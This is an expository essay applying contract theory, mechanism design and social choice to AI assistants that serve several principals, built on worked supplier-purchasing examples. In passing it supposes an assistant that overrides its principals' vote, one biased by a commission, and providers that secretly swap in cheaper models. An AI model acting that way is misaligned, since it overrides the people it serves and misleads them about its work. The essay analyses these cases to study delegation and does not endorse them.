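# Delegation to AI agents that serve several principals with partly observable preferences

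## One agent, several principals, and how welfare loss is measured

In delegation, one party, the agent, acts on behalf of another, the principal. Economists have developed a theory of delegation since the 1970s, mostly for human agents such as employees and contractors. AI systems such as language-model assistants now do some of this work, including booking meetings, answering requests for data and buying supplies. Inside an organisation, one assistant often serves several people who want different things. Those people can lose out because the agent doesn't know what they want, because some of them misstate it, or because the agent does something else. Principal-agent theory, mechanism design (the study of rules for people who hold private information) and social choice (the study of how individual preferences become a collective decision) each measure part of that loss.

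Suppose a company lets an AI assistant choose one supplier for three departments. Each department is a principal. *MPAC* (2026), a proposed protocol for coordinating the AI agents of different owners, defines a principal as an entity on whose behalf an agent acts and to whom the agent is accountable. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, give other office cases, including one in which the chief executive tells the assistant to halt a project while an engineer asks it to continue. They distinguish these from a similar case in which several colleagues supply information but only one person's aims count. Those colleagues are sources, and the assistant has a single principal.

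A utility is a number for how much a principal values an option. The three departments value the two suppliers, A and B, as follows.

| | Supplier A | Supplier B |
|---|---|---|
| Principal 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Principal 2 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Principal 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 1.0 | 1.8 |

Welfare is the sum of the principals' utilities, so A yields 1.0 and B yields 1.8. If the assistant holds a vote, A wins by two to one. Regret is the best attainable welfare minus the welfare attained, here 0.8, and the ratio of best to attained welfare is 1.8. The vote selects the worse supplier because a ballot records which supplier a department prefers but not by how much. Principals 1 and 2 each gain 0.1 when A is chosen over B, while principal 3 loses 1.

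### Adding utilities, or looking at the worst-off

The claim that B is the better supplier depends on adding the values of different departments. If we rescale the table so that each department's worse supplier counts 0 and its better one counts 1, principals 1 and 2 value A at 1 and B at 0, while principal 3 does the reverse. The totals are then 2 for A and 1 for B, which makes A the better supplier. But with only two options, each department would make the same choices on its own behalf under either set of numbers, even between lotteries.

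So the sum needs a common unit. Luce and Raiffa complained in 1957 that there seems to be no "outside thing" against which to measure two people's utilities. *Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (Caradonna and Raines, 2026) responds by looking for a good, possibly an abstract one, of which t extra units raise everybody's utility by exactly t from any starting point. Budget money might be such a good for the departments. If 0.1 stands for €10,000 in all three, principals 1 and 2 would each pay €10,000 to get A, principal 3 would pay €100,000 to avoid it, and comparing 1.0 with 1.8 makes sense.

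Caradonna and Raines prove that a planner who measures utilities in such a unit, and otherwise accepts Kenneth Arrow's axioms for collective choice, must rank options by the sum. But several units may qualify, and they lead to different rules. Examples are John Harsanyi's sum of expected utilities, relative utilitarianism, which uses the 0-to-1 rescaling above, and Nash welfare, the product of the utilities, which becomes a sum after taking logarithms. With the table's numbers, the plain sum and the product (0 for A, 0.16 for B) favour B, while relative utilitarianism favours A. The preferences do not determine the unit, so the planner has to choose it on economic or moral grounds.

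Computer scientists mostly fix the scale of utilities by convention, assuming that each person's utilities add up to 1 over all options ("unit-sum") or that they lie between 0 and 1. Aziz (2019), in *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities*, collects the reasons. Without a fixed scale, the sum of utilities favours whoever has the largest numbers, and anyone can gain influence by inflating their own. A fixed scale gives each person something like one vote. Aziz also lists a reason he calls somewhat "self-serving", which is that researchers have little hope of proving good guarantees without a fixed scale.

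A guarantee about sums also implies a weaker guarantee that doesn't depend on comparing utilities between people, which partly answers readers who reject such comparisons. If an option attains a fraction α of the best possible sum, no other option can give every principal at least 1/α times as much and some principal more than that, because its sum would exceed the maximum. This conclusion still holds if we multiply any single principal's utilities by a constant. But the guarantee is weak. Supplier A satisfies it at α = 1/1.8 simply because B is worse for principals 1 and 2.

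An alternative to the sum is the welfare of the worst-off principal, called egalitarian welfare. In the table it is 0 for A and 0.4 for B, so it ranks them the same way as the sum. The two measures can also disagree. A third supplier worth 0.9 to principals 1 and 2 and 0.1 to principal 3 would win on the sum with a total of 1.9, but its minimum of 0.1 would lose to B's 0.4. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a case in which the sum cannot separate two responses: one is worth 2 to everybody, and the other is worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest. Nash welfare ranks the first higher. Aziz points out a drawback of egalitarian welfare, which is that the principal with the smallest numbers determines it, so it too depends on the scale.

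Most of the formal results use the sum, including those on multi-principal assistance games, in which one agent assists several people whose preferences may differ widely (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020, *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*). Welfare here therefore means the sum, or the average, unless another measure is named. Averaging over the k principals divides regret by k (0.8 becomes about 0.27) and leaves the ratio at 1.8. Organisations may want some principals to count for more than others. Yang and colleagues define the assistant's task as maximising a weighted sum, with priority weights set from outside and hard limits on whose orders prevail and who may learn what. In the purchasing case, A overtakes B only if principal 3's weight is less than a fifth of either colleague's.

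Models with payments usually count the agent's welfare too. The resulting measure, total surplus, is the value of the outcome minus the agent's cost of producing it. Payments cancel out because the agent gains what the principal pays. Total surplus differs from the principals' welfare because a contract can raise the surplus while the agent receives all of the increase.

### Two directions of ignorance

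In classical agency theory, the principal is the party that lacks information. In *Contracts under Moral Hazard and Adverse Selection*, Guruganesh, Schneider and Wang (2020) distinguish two things the principal may not know, and illustrate both with insurance, where the insurer is the principal. Moral hazard is the loss that arises because the principal cannot observe or enforce the agent's action. For example, an insured person may grow careless once the policy covers the damage. Adverse selection is the loss that arises because one party has private information, its "type", before the terms are set. For example, people who are already ill are keener to buy health insurance, and the insurer cannot tell who they are.

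*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) applies both terms to AI agents, and uses "agency loss" for the gap between the outcome the principal intended and what the system does. The three departments face both problems. They cannot easily check whether the assistant compared all the bids or stopped at the second, which is a hidden action. They also cannot tell in advance whether the model they licensed is biased towards certain vendors, which is a hidden type.

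The classical model leaves out the agent's uncertainty about what the principal wants. It can do so because her preferences affect his choice only through the payments she offers. *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) sets out the standard model, in which a contract specifies a payment for each outcome the principal can observe. The principal knows what each outcome is worth to her and sets the payments accordingly. The agent needs only this payment schedule to choose the action that pays him best after costs.

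An AI assistant seldom works under such a schedule. Dütting and colleagues note that providers currently charge by subscription or by the amount of text processed, and mention payment for results as a possibility, for instance when an AI system produces marketing content. Without prices, the assistant must infer what its principals want from their instructions, choices and ratings. This is the second direction of ignorance, in which the agent does not know its principals' preferences. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) traces the alignment problem to this ignorance, because the reward function that designers write down differs from what the designer, the user and other affected people value, much as a contract between humans does not cover every contingency.

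More data of the same kind may not remove this ignorance. Halpern and colleagues show that two populations can produce identical comparison data even when different responses are best for them overall. In the purchasing vote, for example, A would still win two to one if principals 1 and 2 each valued it at 1 instead of 0.5, but it would then be the right choice, with a total of 2.0.

An AI agent with no aims of its own may misunderstand what its user wants. Another may understand the user perfectly but trade the user's interests against those of the platform that runs it. Both problems can occur at once, and they are hard to tell apart from outside because an order placed with a given seller looks the same in either case. *Welfare-Opaque Income* (2026), a paper on taxing people whose AI agents make economic choices for them, uses the term "double unobservability" because outsiders see neither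 the agent's picture of the user's preferences nor the rule that turns this picture into behaviour.

When an agent has several principals, they also know little about one another. Yang and colleagues point out that the assistant may observe more than any one of its users and may have no right to share what it knows. Each principal can then try to influence the agent in its own favor by exaggerating its needs or, in what economists call common agency models, by offering the agent separate rewards.

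This is why so much of the theory concerns incentives. Terms are incentive-compatible if each party does best by reporting truthfully or by taking the intended action. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, in its background paper *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), credits the idea to Leonid Hurwicz, who in 1972 required that honesty be each participant's best choice whatever the others do. A rule that meets this requirement for its principals is strategyproof. A weaker version, Bayesian incentive compatibility, requires only that honesty be each participant's best choice in expectation, given what they believe about the others and provided that the others are honest too.

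### Distortion

The ratio of 1.8 depends on one particular table of utilities, which an agent that sees only the votes doesn't have. Distortion instead measures the worst case. In *Distortion in Social Choice Problems*, Anshelevich, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues (2021) define a voting rule's distortion as the largest possible ratio of the best attainable welfare to the welfare of the option chosen, over all utilities and the rankings they produce. (Their "agents" are the voters, who correspond to principals here.) A distortion of 1 means no loss. In their opening example, half the voters prefer a and half prefer b. If a wins, its supporters may value both options at about ½, while everyone else values b at 1 and a at 0. With n voters, a is then worth about n/4 and b about 3n/4, a ratio of about 3.

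*Computational Aspects of Distortion* (2026) also defines this quantity for a single set of rankings, which suits the purchasing case. If the agent knows the two-to-one vote for A but not the table, and each department's two utilities add up to 1, then A's supporters each value it at ½ or more. A's total is therefore at least 1 and B's is at most 2, so the worst ratio for choosing A is 2. The worst case for choosing B is that principals 1 and 2 value it at 0 while principal 3 is indifferent, which gives totals of 0.5 for B and 2.5 for A, a ratio of 5. An agent that wants to minimize the worst-case ratio should therefore pick A over B, even though A is the worse supplier in the table. It can do better by choosing at random. If it picks A with probability 8/13 and B otherwise, the two worst cases give the same ratio, and the best welfare is never more than 13/9, or about 1.44, times the expected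 welfare of the draw.

All of this depends on the assumption about the scale. *Optimized Distortion and Proportional Fairness in Voting* (2022) considers the case without that assumption, where some people may care enormously and others hardly at all. The distortion of every rule then grows at least in proportion to m, the number of options. Choosing an option at random, without reading any ballots, already achieves that rate, since the best option is chosen with probability 1/m.

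### An accounting of the loss

Regret can be split by its source. The split needs a reference rule, meaning a procedure that the principals have agreed on for turning reports into a choice, and four amounts of welfare: the best attainable; what the rule would yield if all principals reported honestly; what it yields on the reports they really make; and what the agent's actual choice yields. Subtracting each from the one before gives

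total regret = loss from missing information + loss from misreporting + loss from the agent's own conduct.

The middle amounts cancel, so the equation holds whatever the numbers are, but it proves nothing about how large any entry will be. The purchasing example shows how the entries change. In the cases marked "scores", each department gives each supplier a number between 0 and 1, and the rule picks the supplier with the higher total.

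| Case | Missing information | Misreporting | Agent's conduct | Total regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote, all honest, agent buys A as the vote requires | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Scores, principal 1 reports 1 for A and 0 for B | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Scores, all honest, agent buys A to earn a commission | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Vote, all honest, agent overrides it and buys B | 0.8 | 0 | −0.8 | 0 |
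| Vote, principal 2 votes for B against its own preference | 0.8 | −0.8 | 0 | 0 |

The first three cases end with the same purchase and the same loss, but they call for different remedies: better questions, better incentives for the principals, or better control of the agent. In the second case, a single department causes the loss by exaggerating, which raises A's reported total to 1.5, against 1.4 for B. The department gains 0.1, while the group loses 0.8.

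The last two cases contain negative entries. The second and third entries can be negative when a false report or a disobedient agent happens to undo the damage of a poor rule, but the first cannot, because no outcome beats the best attainable welfare. *Welfare-Opaque Income* has a similar result for a single user. No delegated choice beats the best one the user could have made directly from the same options, but a small change in what the agent does can raise or lower welfare. This evidence still doesn't support welcoming an agent that overrides votes. The assistant that bought B was right about these three departments, but it could not have known that from the votes alone.

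The entries also depend on the reference rule. If the assistant chose to hold a vote when it could have asked for scores, one could attribute the 0.8 to its conduct instead of to missing information. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) also divides agency loss into terms, but its information term covers what the principal doesn't know about the agent, rather than what the agent doesn't know about the principals.

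Adding published bounds for the three entries can overstate the possible regret, and the sum may not be a valid bound at all. In the example, each entry can reach 0.8, which gives a sum of 2.4, but the regret from choosing between A and B cannot exceed 0.8. The sum is too high because the worst cases for the separate entries do not occur together. It is still a valid upper bound, because all the entries refer to the same utilities and the same measure of welfare. Published bounds often differ in these respects. One may assume unit-sum utilities and another utilities between 0 and 1, or one may limit a ratio and another a difference. A distortion bound for voters and a bound on the surplus lost under a payment contract limit different quantities, so adding them does not give a valid bound.

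## Hidden actions and hidden types with a single principal

Economists have mostly studied the last source of loss, the agent's own conduct, in settings with a single principal. Principals then can't disagree about what the agent should do or gain by misleading each other, because there is only one. Suppose the company in the purchasing example knows what it wants and an outside provider runs the assistant. The company can try to influence the provider by paying for results, or it can limit what the assistant may do.

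### Effort the principal cannot see

A thorough search for a supplier costs the provider €3,000 in computing and staff time and finds a good supplier with probability 0.8. A cursory search costs nothing and succeeds with probability 0.2. The company learns whether the supplier is good but not how the assistant searched, so the contract can only set payments s for success and f for failure. Under limited liability, neither payment can be negative. The company and the provider care only about their average payoffs.

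The provider prefers the thorough search if

0.8s + 0.2f − 3 ≥ 0.2s + 0.8f,

which simplifies to s − f ≥ 5. The cheapest contract that satisfies this condition pays nothing for failure and a bonus of 5 for success. The provider then receives 4 on average, spends 3 and keeps 1. Economists call this 1 a rent, meaning pay beyond what covers the agent's costs.

If a good supplier is worth v to the company, the thorough search adds 0.6v on average, so it is worth its cost of 3 when v is at least 5. But the company compares what remains after the bonus, 0.8(v − 5), with the 0.2v it gets by paying nothing. It therefore pays for the search only if v is at least 20/3, or about 6.67. When v is between 5 and 6.67, the search would raise total surplus but doesn't happen. The table shows the case v = 6.

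| | Bonus of 5, thorough search | No bonus, cursory search |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value to the company | 4.8 | 1.2 |
| Provider's cost | 3 | 0 |
| Total surplus | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| Expected payment | 4 | 0 |
| Company's gain | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Provider's gain | 1 | 0 |

The company does better without the bonus, so it doesn't pay it, and total surplus falls from 1.8 to 1.2. In general the lost surplus is 0.6v − 3, which rises from 0 at v = 5 to almost 1 just below v = 6.67. From there on the company pays the bonus and no surplus is lost, but the provider still takes its rent of 1, which is also a loss if we count only the company's welfare.

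The loss comes from limited liability. If the provider could receive 4 after success and pay a penalty of 1 after failure, the two outcomes would still differ by 5, and the expected payment would be 3. The company would then order the search whenever v is at least 5 and keep the whole surplus.

Dütting and colleagues point out that with more actions and outcomes, the best contract may pay less for a better result, and small changes in the probabilities can alter it. In their example the possible outcomes are worth 0, 1 and 7, and the agent can spend 0, 1 or 2 on effort. The largest attainable surplus is 4. The best contract pays 3 for the top outcome and nothing otherwise, which leaves the principal 3.5.

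A linear contract, which gives the agent a fixed share of the value, leaves the principal at most 3 in that example. With n possible actions, the best linear contract always gives her at least 1/n of the largest attainable surplus, but in some cases the best contract of any kind earns her nearly n times as much as the best linear one. Those cases need many actions and an enormous spread in both costs and rewards. Someone who hires an AI system usually doesn't know everything it could do. Dütting and colleagues report Gabriel Carroll's 2015 result that, under broad assumptions, a linear contract gives the best worst-case guarantee to a principal who knows only some of the agent's possible actions.

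No payment schedule can induce an action if some mixture of other actions takes the agent less effort and produces the same probabilities of every observable outcome. In the purchasing case, a cursory search with a polished report may be indistinguishable from a thorough one, even in how often the supplier seems to work out. Penalties don't help. Raising or lowering every payment by the same amount leaves the comparison between the two searches unchanged.

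*Contracting for LLM Delegation* (Sreenivas and Larson, 2026) applies the theory to a provider that secretly chooses both a language model and how many tokens (the units of text a model processes) to use on a task. The customer sees only the quality of the answer and pays the provider a share r of its value. Quality rises with the number of tokens and levels off at a ceiling M. The provider uses no tokens unless r exceeds a threshold τ, which is the cost of a token divided by the value of the first token. Above the threshold, quality is M(1 − τ/r). The customer keeps a fraction 1 − r of the answer's value and does best by offering r = √τ.

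For example, if M is 100 and τ is 0.04, the customer offers a fifth of the value and gets an answer of quality 80. The token budget that maximises total surplus would give quality 96. Total surplus is about 73.6 instead of 83.1, so the customer knowingly buys an answer worse than the efficient one, much as the company does at v = 6.

When the provider can choose between a cheap model and a better, more expensive one, it often switches once the share the customer offers reaches a critical level. Below that level, offering a slightly larger share gets the customer more tokens from the cheap model. Sreenivas and Larson fitted their curves to six pairs of open-weight models answering mathematics and general knowledge questions, then let simple learning algorithms play customer and provider. The algorithms settled close to the predicted contracts, which shows that they can learn such contracts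 by trial and error. But the experiment is not evidence that a language model tries harder for more money, because the algorithms were built to maximise the payoffs in the economic model.

### Costs the principal does not know

Now suppose the company can check the work but doesn't know what it costs the provider. A task is worth 4 to the company. The provider's cost is 1 or 3, each with probability ½, and only the provider knows which. The task is worth doing in both cases, and the expected surplus is ½ × 3 + ½ × 1 = 2.

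Suppose a task is worth 4 to a company, and the provider's cost, which only the provider knows, is equally likely to be 1 or 3. If the company offers 3, either type of provider accepts and the company keeps 1. If it offers 1, only a low-cost provider accepts, so the company gains 3 half the time, or 1.5 on average. The company therefore offers 1, and expected surplus falls from 2 to 1.5 because a high-cost provider declines. To avoid that loss, the company would have to offer 3, which would give a low-cost provider a rent of 2. It would do so if the task were worth 5 or more.

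Haggling or a menu of contracts might do better than a single price. The revelation principle makes it possible to settle this without examining every procedure. The principal can replace any procedure with one that asks the agent for its type and then produces the outcome the agent would have brought about under the original. If the agent would have lied under the original, the new procedure already gives it the outcome of that lie, so it has no reason to misreport its type. The principal therefore loses nothing by considering only rules under which honesty is best for the agent.

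For the task worth 4, let a provider that reports a high cost get the job with probability p, at an average payment of 3p that just covers its costs. A low-cost provider could make the same report and gain 2p, so an honest report of low cost must earn it at least that much. The company's expected gain is then

½(3 − 2p) + ½p = 1.5 − ½p,

which is largest at p = 0. Excluding the high-cost provider is therefore the best the company can do by any procedure, and the loss of 0.5 comes from the missing information itself.

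Roger Myerson extended the revelation principle to hidden actions in 1982. *Generalized Principal-Agency* (Gan, Han and colleagues, 2024) restates his result as saying that there is always an optimal mechanism in which the agent reports its type, the principal makes her own move and recommends an action, and the agent does best by reporting honestly and following the recommendation. The mechanism must deter every combination of lying and disobedience as well as each one separately, because an agent might gain only by doing both, for example by claiming that the job is hard and then putting in little effort. If there are finitely many types and actions, the principal can find the best mechanism by solving a linear programme. This form of the principle fails when several principals contract with the same agent independently.

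Guruganesh and colleagues study how badly a principal can do when effort and type are both hidden. Their agent has n possible actions and one of T types. The type determines how effective each action is, but each action costs the same for every type. They compare the principal's profit with the largest attainable surplus and prove that the best linear contract secures at least a fraction of order 1/(n log T) of that surplus. For some problems, no linear contract does better.

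The proof compares the principal's profit with the largest surplus by expressing both in terms of U(r), the agent's average gain when it receives a share r of the value. The largest surplus is U(1), because an agent that receives everything chooses the efficient action. The principal's profit is (1 − r) times the slope of U at r. In the worst case, the surplus a type can generate falls off as 1, ½, ⅓ and so on. To get t types to work, the principal has to cut her margin to roughly 1/t of what it was, so her profit hardly changes however many she attracts. The sum of the series grows like log T, which explains the logarithm in the bound.

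Guruganesh and colleagues also show that a principal who knew the type and wrote a separate contract for each could still fall short of the full surplus by a factor of order n, because effort stays hidden. If she doesn't know the type, even the best menu of contracts can earn less than those separate contracts by a factor of order n log T. The two factors don't multiply, because the best menu earns at least as much as the best linear contract and so never falls short of the full surplus by more than a factor of order n log T. They show that a menu can improve on the best single contract by a factor of 2, but could not determine how large the improvement can be. Even with five actions, finding a single contract or a menu whose profit is within a small percentage of the best is NP-hard, whereas the best linear contract is easy to compute.

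These bounds concern the principal's profit, so when the ratio is bad, the surplus may have gone to the agent rather than been lost. The logarithmic bound also requires costs to be the same for all types, which excludes the two providers above, whose costs were 1 and 3. If costs vary by type, the guarantee weakens to a factor of order nT. It improves to order log(nT) if the costs are evenly spaced, as they would be for an agent that decides how many equal units of computation to buy.

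### Limiting what the agent may do

Many principals can't tie payment to results, but they can restrict the agent's choices. For example, the company might let the assistant choose the size of an order up to some limit. Bengt Holmström modelled this situation in the 1970s, and *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States* (Anesi and Seidmann, 2009) summarises the basic version of his model. The state θ is the best order size for the company, measured as a fraction of the largest possible order. The assistant observes θ, but the company knows only that every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. If the assistant orders a, the company loses (a − θ)². The assistant prefers to order θ + b, with b = 0.2 in this example, perhaps because the provider earns a commission.

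An assistant with full freedom orders θ + 0.2 every time, and the company loses 0.2² = 0.040. If the company fixes the order in advance, its best choice is ½, and its average loss is the variance of θ, 1/12 or about 0.083. Now suppose that it imposes a cap c. The assistant orders θ + b in states up to c − b and exactly c in higher ones, so the average loss is

L(c) = b²(c − b) + [(1 − c)³ + b³]/3.

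The derivative is b² − (1 − c)², which is zero at c = 1 − b = 0.8. This fits the general rule in *Benefiting from Bias* (Ball and Gao, 2023) that the cap should equal the company's average favourite order over the states in which the cap binds. Here the cap binds from state 0.6 upwards, and those states average 0.8. The loss is 0.04 in the lower 60 per cent of states and averages 0.4²/12 in the rest, so the overall average is about 0.029.

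| What the assistant may order | Average loss | Loss in the worst state |
|---|---|---|
| Any amount | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| Any amount up to 0.8 | 0.029 | 0.040 |
| Only 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.250 |

The cap falls as the bias grows. At b = 0.5, the cap is ½, the assistant always orders the maximum allowed, and delegation has no value.

Holmström proved that no other fixed set of permitted orders beats the best interval when states are uniform, losses are quadratic and the bias is constant. *Optimal delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2008) gives more general conditions for an interval to be optimal and shows that they hold when the agent's preferences are close enough to the principal's. The distribution of states also matters. In an example from *Random Cap* (Jia, 2026), the company's ideal order is either 0.4 or 0.9, with equal probability, and the bias is 0.1. If the company permits only these two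 amounts, the assistant always picks the right one and the loss is zero, whereas the best cap gives an expected loss of 0.005.

Anesi and Seidmann study the general case of finitely many equally likely, evenly spaced states. The best permitted set then usually leaves gaps between amounts, so that the agent can't choose a slightly higher one. With a bias of 0.2 and possible states 0, ½ and 1, permitting only these three amounts eliminates the loss, because the agent's preferred amount is always closer to the right amount than to the next one up. As the number of states grows, the optimal set approaches Holmström's interval.

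They also find that the principal may be better off with an agent who knows less. In the uniform example, suppose that the assistant learns only whether the state is above or below ½, and may order only 0.25 or 0.75. Its average ideal is 0.45 in the lower half, which is closer to 0.25, and 0.95 in the upper half, which is closer to 0.75, so it orders the company's best amount for each half. The average loss is 0.5²/12, or about 0.021, compared with 0.029 for a fully informed assistant under the best cap. If a fully informed assistant had the same two options, it would order 0.75 whenever the state was above 0.3, and the average loss would be about 0.041. So a company worried about a biased assistant might gain by withholding detail from it, as long as it also restricts the choices.

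*Delegation without Priors* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) considers a company that has no idea how likely different states are, and looks for the rule with the smallest loss in its worst state. For biases up to ½, no fixed rule can guarantee a loss below b², which is 0.040 in the example and which full freedom already achieves. The cap of 0.8 has the same worst-case loss, so the company can impose it to reduce its average loss without weakening its guarantee. Choosing the permitted set at random lowers the worst-case loss, but at a bias of 0.2 the optimal random rule only lowers it to about 0.039. The gain is larger at a bias of 0.5, where the loss falls from 0.25 to about 0.17. Jia shows that randomly drawn caps are optimal in the worst case when the company knows only the average of the state distribution, provided that this average exceeds the bias.

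All these results assume that the assistant knows the relevant facts without effort. Ball and Gao let the agent decide how hard to work at learning the state, which brings back the hidden action. A company facing a small bias should then forbid orders close to what the assistant would choose if it had learned nothing, which in the example is 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7. An assistant that stays ignorant must then order an amount it dislikes, so it has a reason to investigate. The company loses little from this ban because it never wanted an uninformed order of 0.7. If the agent were unbiased, the ban would rule out the order the company itself would prefer without further information. Ball and Gao show that a principal therefore prefers a slightly biased agent to an unbiased one when the burden of effort falls within a certain range.

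### Two principals who want different amounts

Let the assistant now serve two departments, one of which would order θ − d/2 and the other θ + d/2. The distance d measures their disagreement. For any order a, their average loss is

½(a − θ + d/2)² + ½(a − θ − d/2)² = (a − θ)² + d²/4.

The first term is the agent's error, measured from the midpoint between the two departments' ideal amounts. The second doesn't depend on a, so no agent can reduce it, however capable or loyal. With d = 0.4, the second term is 0.04. The best cap is still 0.8, but the average loss under it rises from 0.029 to 0.069. For k principals, the second term becomes the variance of their ideal amounts.

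Regret excludes the disagreement term because even the best order doesn't remove it. A company that judges its assistant by the departments' complaints would blame the assistant for all 0.069, although better behaviour could recover only 0.029.

The same equation shows that an assistant loyal to one department can look biased to the group. With d = 0.4, an assistant that faithfully serves the department with the larger ideal always orders θ + 0.2, just as the commission-driven assistant does. Its favoured department loses nothing, the other loses 0.16, and the average loss is 0.08. A cap of 0.8 would limit this assistant as well.

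The split between error and disagreement depends on quadratic losses and equal weights. If the departments had unequal weights, the agent should aim closer to the one with more weight, and the unavoidable loss from disagreement would shrink. For the worse-off department alone, the loss is (|a − θ| + d/2)², which does not separate into those two parts. An error of 0.2 adds far more to this loss when the departments disagree.

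### Does the theory apply to an agent that nobody pays?

In *Agents Require Metacognitive and Strategic Reasoning*, a forecast about future labour markets for AI agents, Zhang, Liu and van der Schaar (2025) argue that moral hazard and adverse selection arise wherever information is incomplete, whatever the participants are like. On this view, a theory about bonuses and effort can apply to a language model even though it doesn't receive wages or get tired. But hidden information does harm only when something also favours the worse action. In the search example, if a thorough search cost the provider nothing, the provider would need no bonus to do one, and the company would lose nothing by being unable to watch. Zhang and colleagues suggest that faults in training, the provider's wish for profit, billing by the token and the cost of computation could each favour the worse action.

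Training comes closest to paying the model itself, since reward shapes behaviour somewhat as pay does. But reward points cost the developer nothing and can be negative, so limited liability doesn't bind, the provider's rent of 1 has no counterpart, and the loss of 0.6 at v = 6 would disappear. The limit on what any contract can induce still applies. If graders can't distinguish a thorough search from a cursory one with a polished report, no reward schedule based on their grades will favour the thorough search.

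*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) describes a game by Kirshner and colleagues in which language models played both principal and agent, and the agents could choose costly effort. The models preferred enforceable incentive contracts to arrangements based on trust, and their play moved closer to what theory predicts when they deliberated more. This is evidence that models can reason about incentives when a game spells them out, but it doesn't establish whether a deployed assistant skimps on work when nobody has mentioned a cost.

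A stronger reply is that the provider has interests of its own. It is a firm with costs and revenue, and it controls the assistant. In *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, Stocker and Lehr (2025) use the term "shadow principals" for developers, platforms and advertisers whose aims may shape an assistant that supposedly works for its user. The user may not know these principals exist. The commission behind the bias of 0.2 would be one such influence.

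Customers can't see how much computation a provider uses, so the provider can save money by using less. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (2026) describes the resulting incentive to substitute a cheaper, lower-quality model without telling them. Under per-token billing, the provider gains from needlessly long answers, while under a flat subscription it gains from answers that use little computation. Payment for performance would counter both incentives, but it requires evaluating the answers, which costs money and is sometimes inaccurate.

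Such mistakes are expensive even when rare. Suppose the company's check of the supplier gives the wrong verdict one time in ten. A thorough search then leads to a favourable verdict with probability 0.74 and a cursory one with probability 0.26. The bonus must rise from 5 to 6.25 to make up for the smaller difference between these probabilities, and the expected payment rises from 4 to about 4.6. The company now pays for a thorough search only if a good supplier is worth at least 7.7, compared with 6.67 under a perfect check. With v = 7, the error rate alone stops a thorough search that would have raised the surplus.

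So the moral hazard model still applies, but to the firm behind the assistant. The screening model also still applies to a provider with private costs, because the provider can reveal its costs by turning down a price that is too low. Screening doesn't help the company find out whether the assistant itself has a hidden bias. The assistant has no costs of its own to cover and no reason to refuse a price, so the company has to test it instead.

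Holmström's model applies directly to the assistant because it requires no wages or fatigue, only an agent whose choices lean in a known direction and a limit that the agent can't evade. The company needs only a rough idea of the size of the bias. A cap of 0.8 raises its average loss by only 0.003 if the assistant turns out to be unbiased, and reduces it by 0.011 if the bias is 0.2. He and colleagues prove a similar result for the worst case, where their optimal rule stays optimal if the company knows only an upper limit on the bias. The direction of the bias matters more than its size, since a cap doesn't correct an assistant that orders too little. The model's assumption that the agent observes θ fits AI least well, because an assistant that buys for several departments has to work out the right order from what they tell it.

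## Several principals who each reward the same agent

Departments that share an assistant may each have a budget and a contract with its provider. Economists use the term common agency for cases where several principals separately set incentives for one agent. *Common Agency* (Bernheim and Whinston, 1986) sets out the standard model. The principals announce their payment schemes at the same time. The agent sees all the offers, then chooses an action or declines to take part. The principals can't observe the action, but they all observe the outcome, and each can base its payment on that outcome. Payments may be negative, and the agent cares only about their sum.

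Common agency can arise by choice, as when several manufacturers sell through the same broker or several departments license the same AI assistant. It can also come with the agent's position, as when a brand manager answers to both the marketing director and the finance director, or a firm pays taxes to two levels of government.

### Two departments and one search

The provider from the previous section can search thoroughly at a cost of 3, which raises the probability of finding a good supplier from 0.2 to 0.8. Suppose two departments each value a good supplier at 4, and payments can't be negative. As before, the provider searches thoroughly only if the bonuses for success add up to at least 5. The offers are in equilibrium if neither department can gain by changing only its own offer. Here are two equilibria.

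| | Each offers 2.5 | Each offers nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Thorough | Cursory |
| Gain of each department | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Provider's gain | 1 | 0 |
| Total surplus | 3.4 | 1.6 |

If one department withdraws its 2.5, the provider goes back to the cursory search and that department's gain falls from 1.2 to 0.8. If both offer nothing, a department that wants a thorough search must pay the whole bonus of 5 for a supplier worth 4 to it, and would lose 0.8 on average. Offering nothing is therefore also a stable equilibrium, although both departments prefer the one in which each offers 2.5. Since they want the same thing, the only problem is a failure to coordinate. A merged department would value a good supplier at 8 and would always pay the bonus, because its gain would be 2.4 instead of 1.6.

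With more departments, this failure is possible over a wider range of total values. A merged department pays once a good supplier is worth 6.67 to it. Separate departments can all offer nothing in equilibrium as long as each values a good supplier at less than 6.67. Ten departments could therefore value a good supplier at more than 60 in total and still all offer nothing.

Bernheim and Whinston prove that the principals' combined offers induce any equilibrium action at the lowest possible cost. Any principal can use its own offer to cancel the others' payments and substitute a different total, so if a cheaper total induced the same action, some principal would switch to it.

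But the action may be the wrong one. Whether separate offers can produce the best action depends mainly on whether principals who cooperated fully could get it as cheaply as if they could observe it. They could if the agent is risk-neutral, doesn't care which action it takes, or already prefers the action that suits them. Separate offers can then produce the best action in an equilibrium that no group of principals could jointly improve on. In the search example, this requires dropping limited liability. Each department could then pay 2 after success and collect 0.5 after failure. The provider would search thoroughly and break even, and each department would gain 1.7. Offering nothing is still an equilibrium, but the two departments could agree to leave it.

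Bernheim and Whinston show that when hidden effort would cause a loss even if the principals cooperated, acting separately generally adds a further loss. Their proof assumes a risk-averse agent whose effort responds smoothly to pay. When the agent has only a few possible actions, separate principals can sometimes still match the cooperative outcome, as they do here with two bonuses of 2.5.

### Free-riding when effort is a matter of degree

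When the agent can vary its effort by small amounts, principals may underpay it even if they coordinate on the best equilibrium. Bernheim and Whinston explain that each of k principals weighs only 1/k of the benefit of extra effort against the full extra cost of inducing it.

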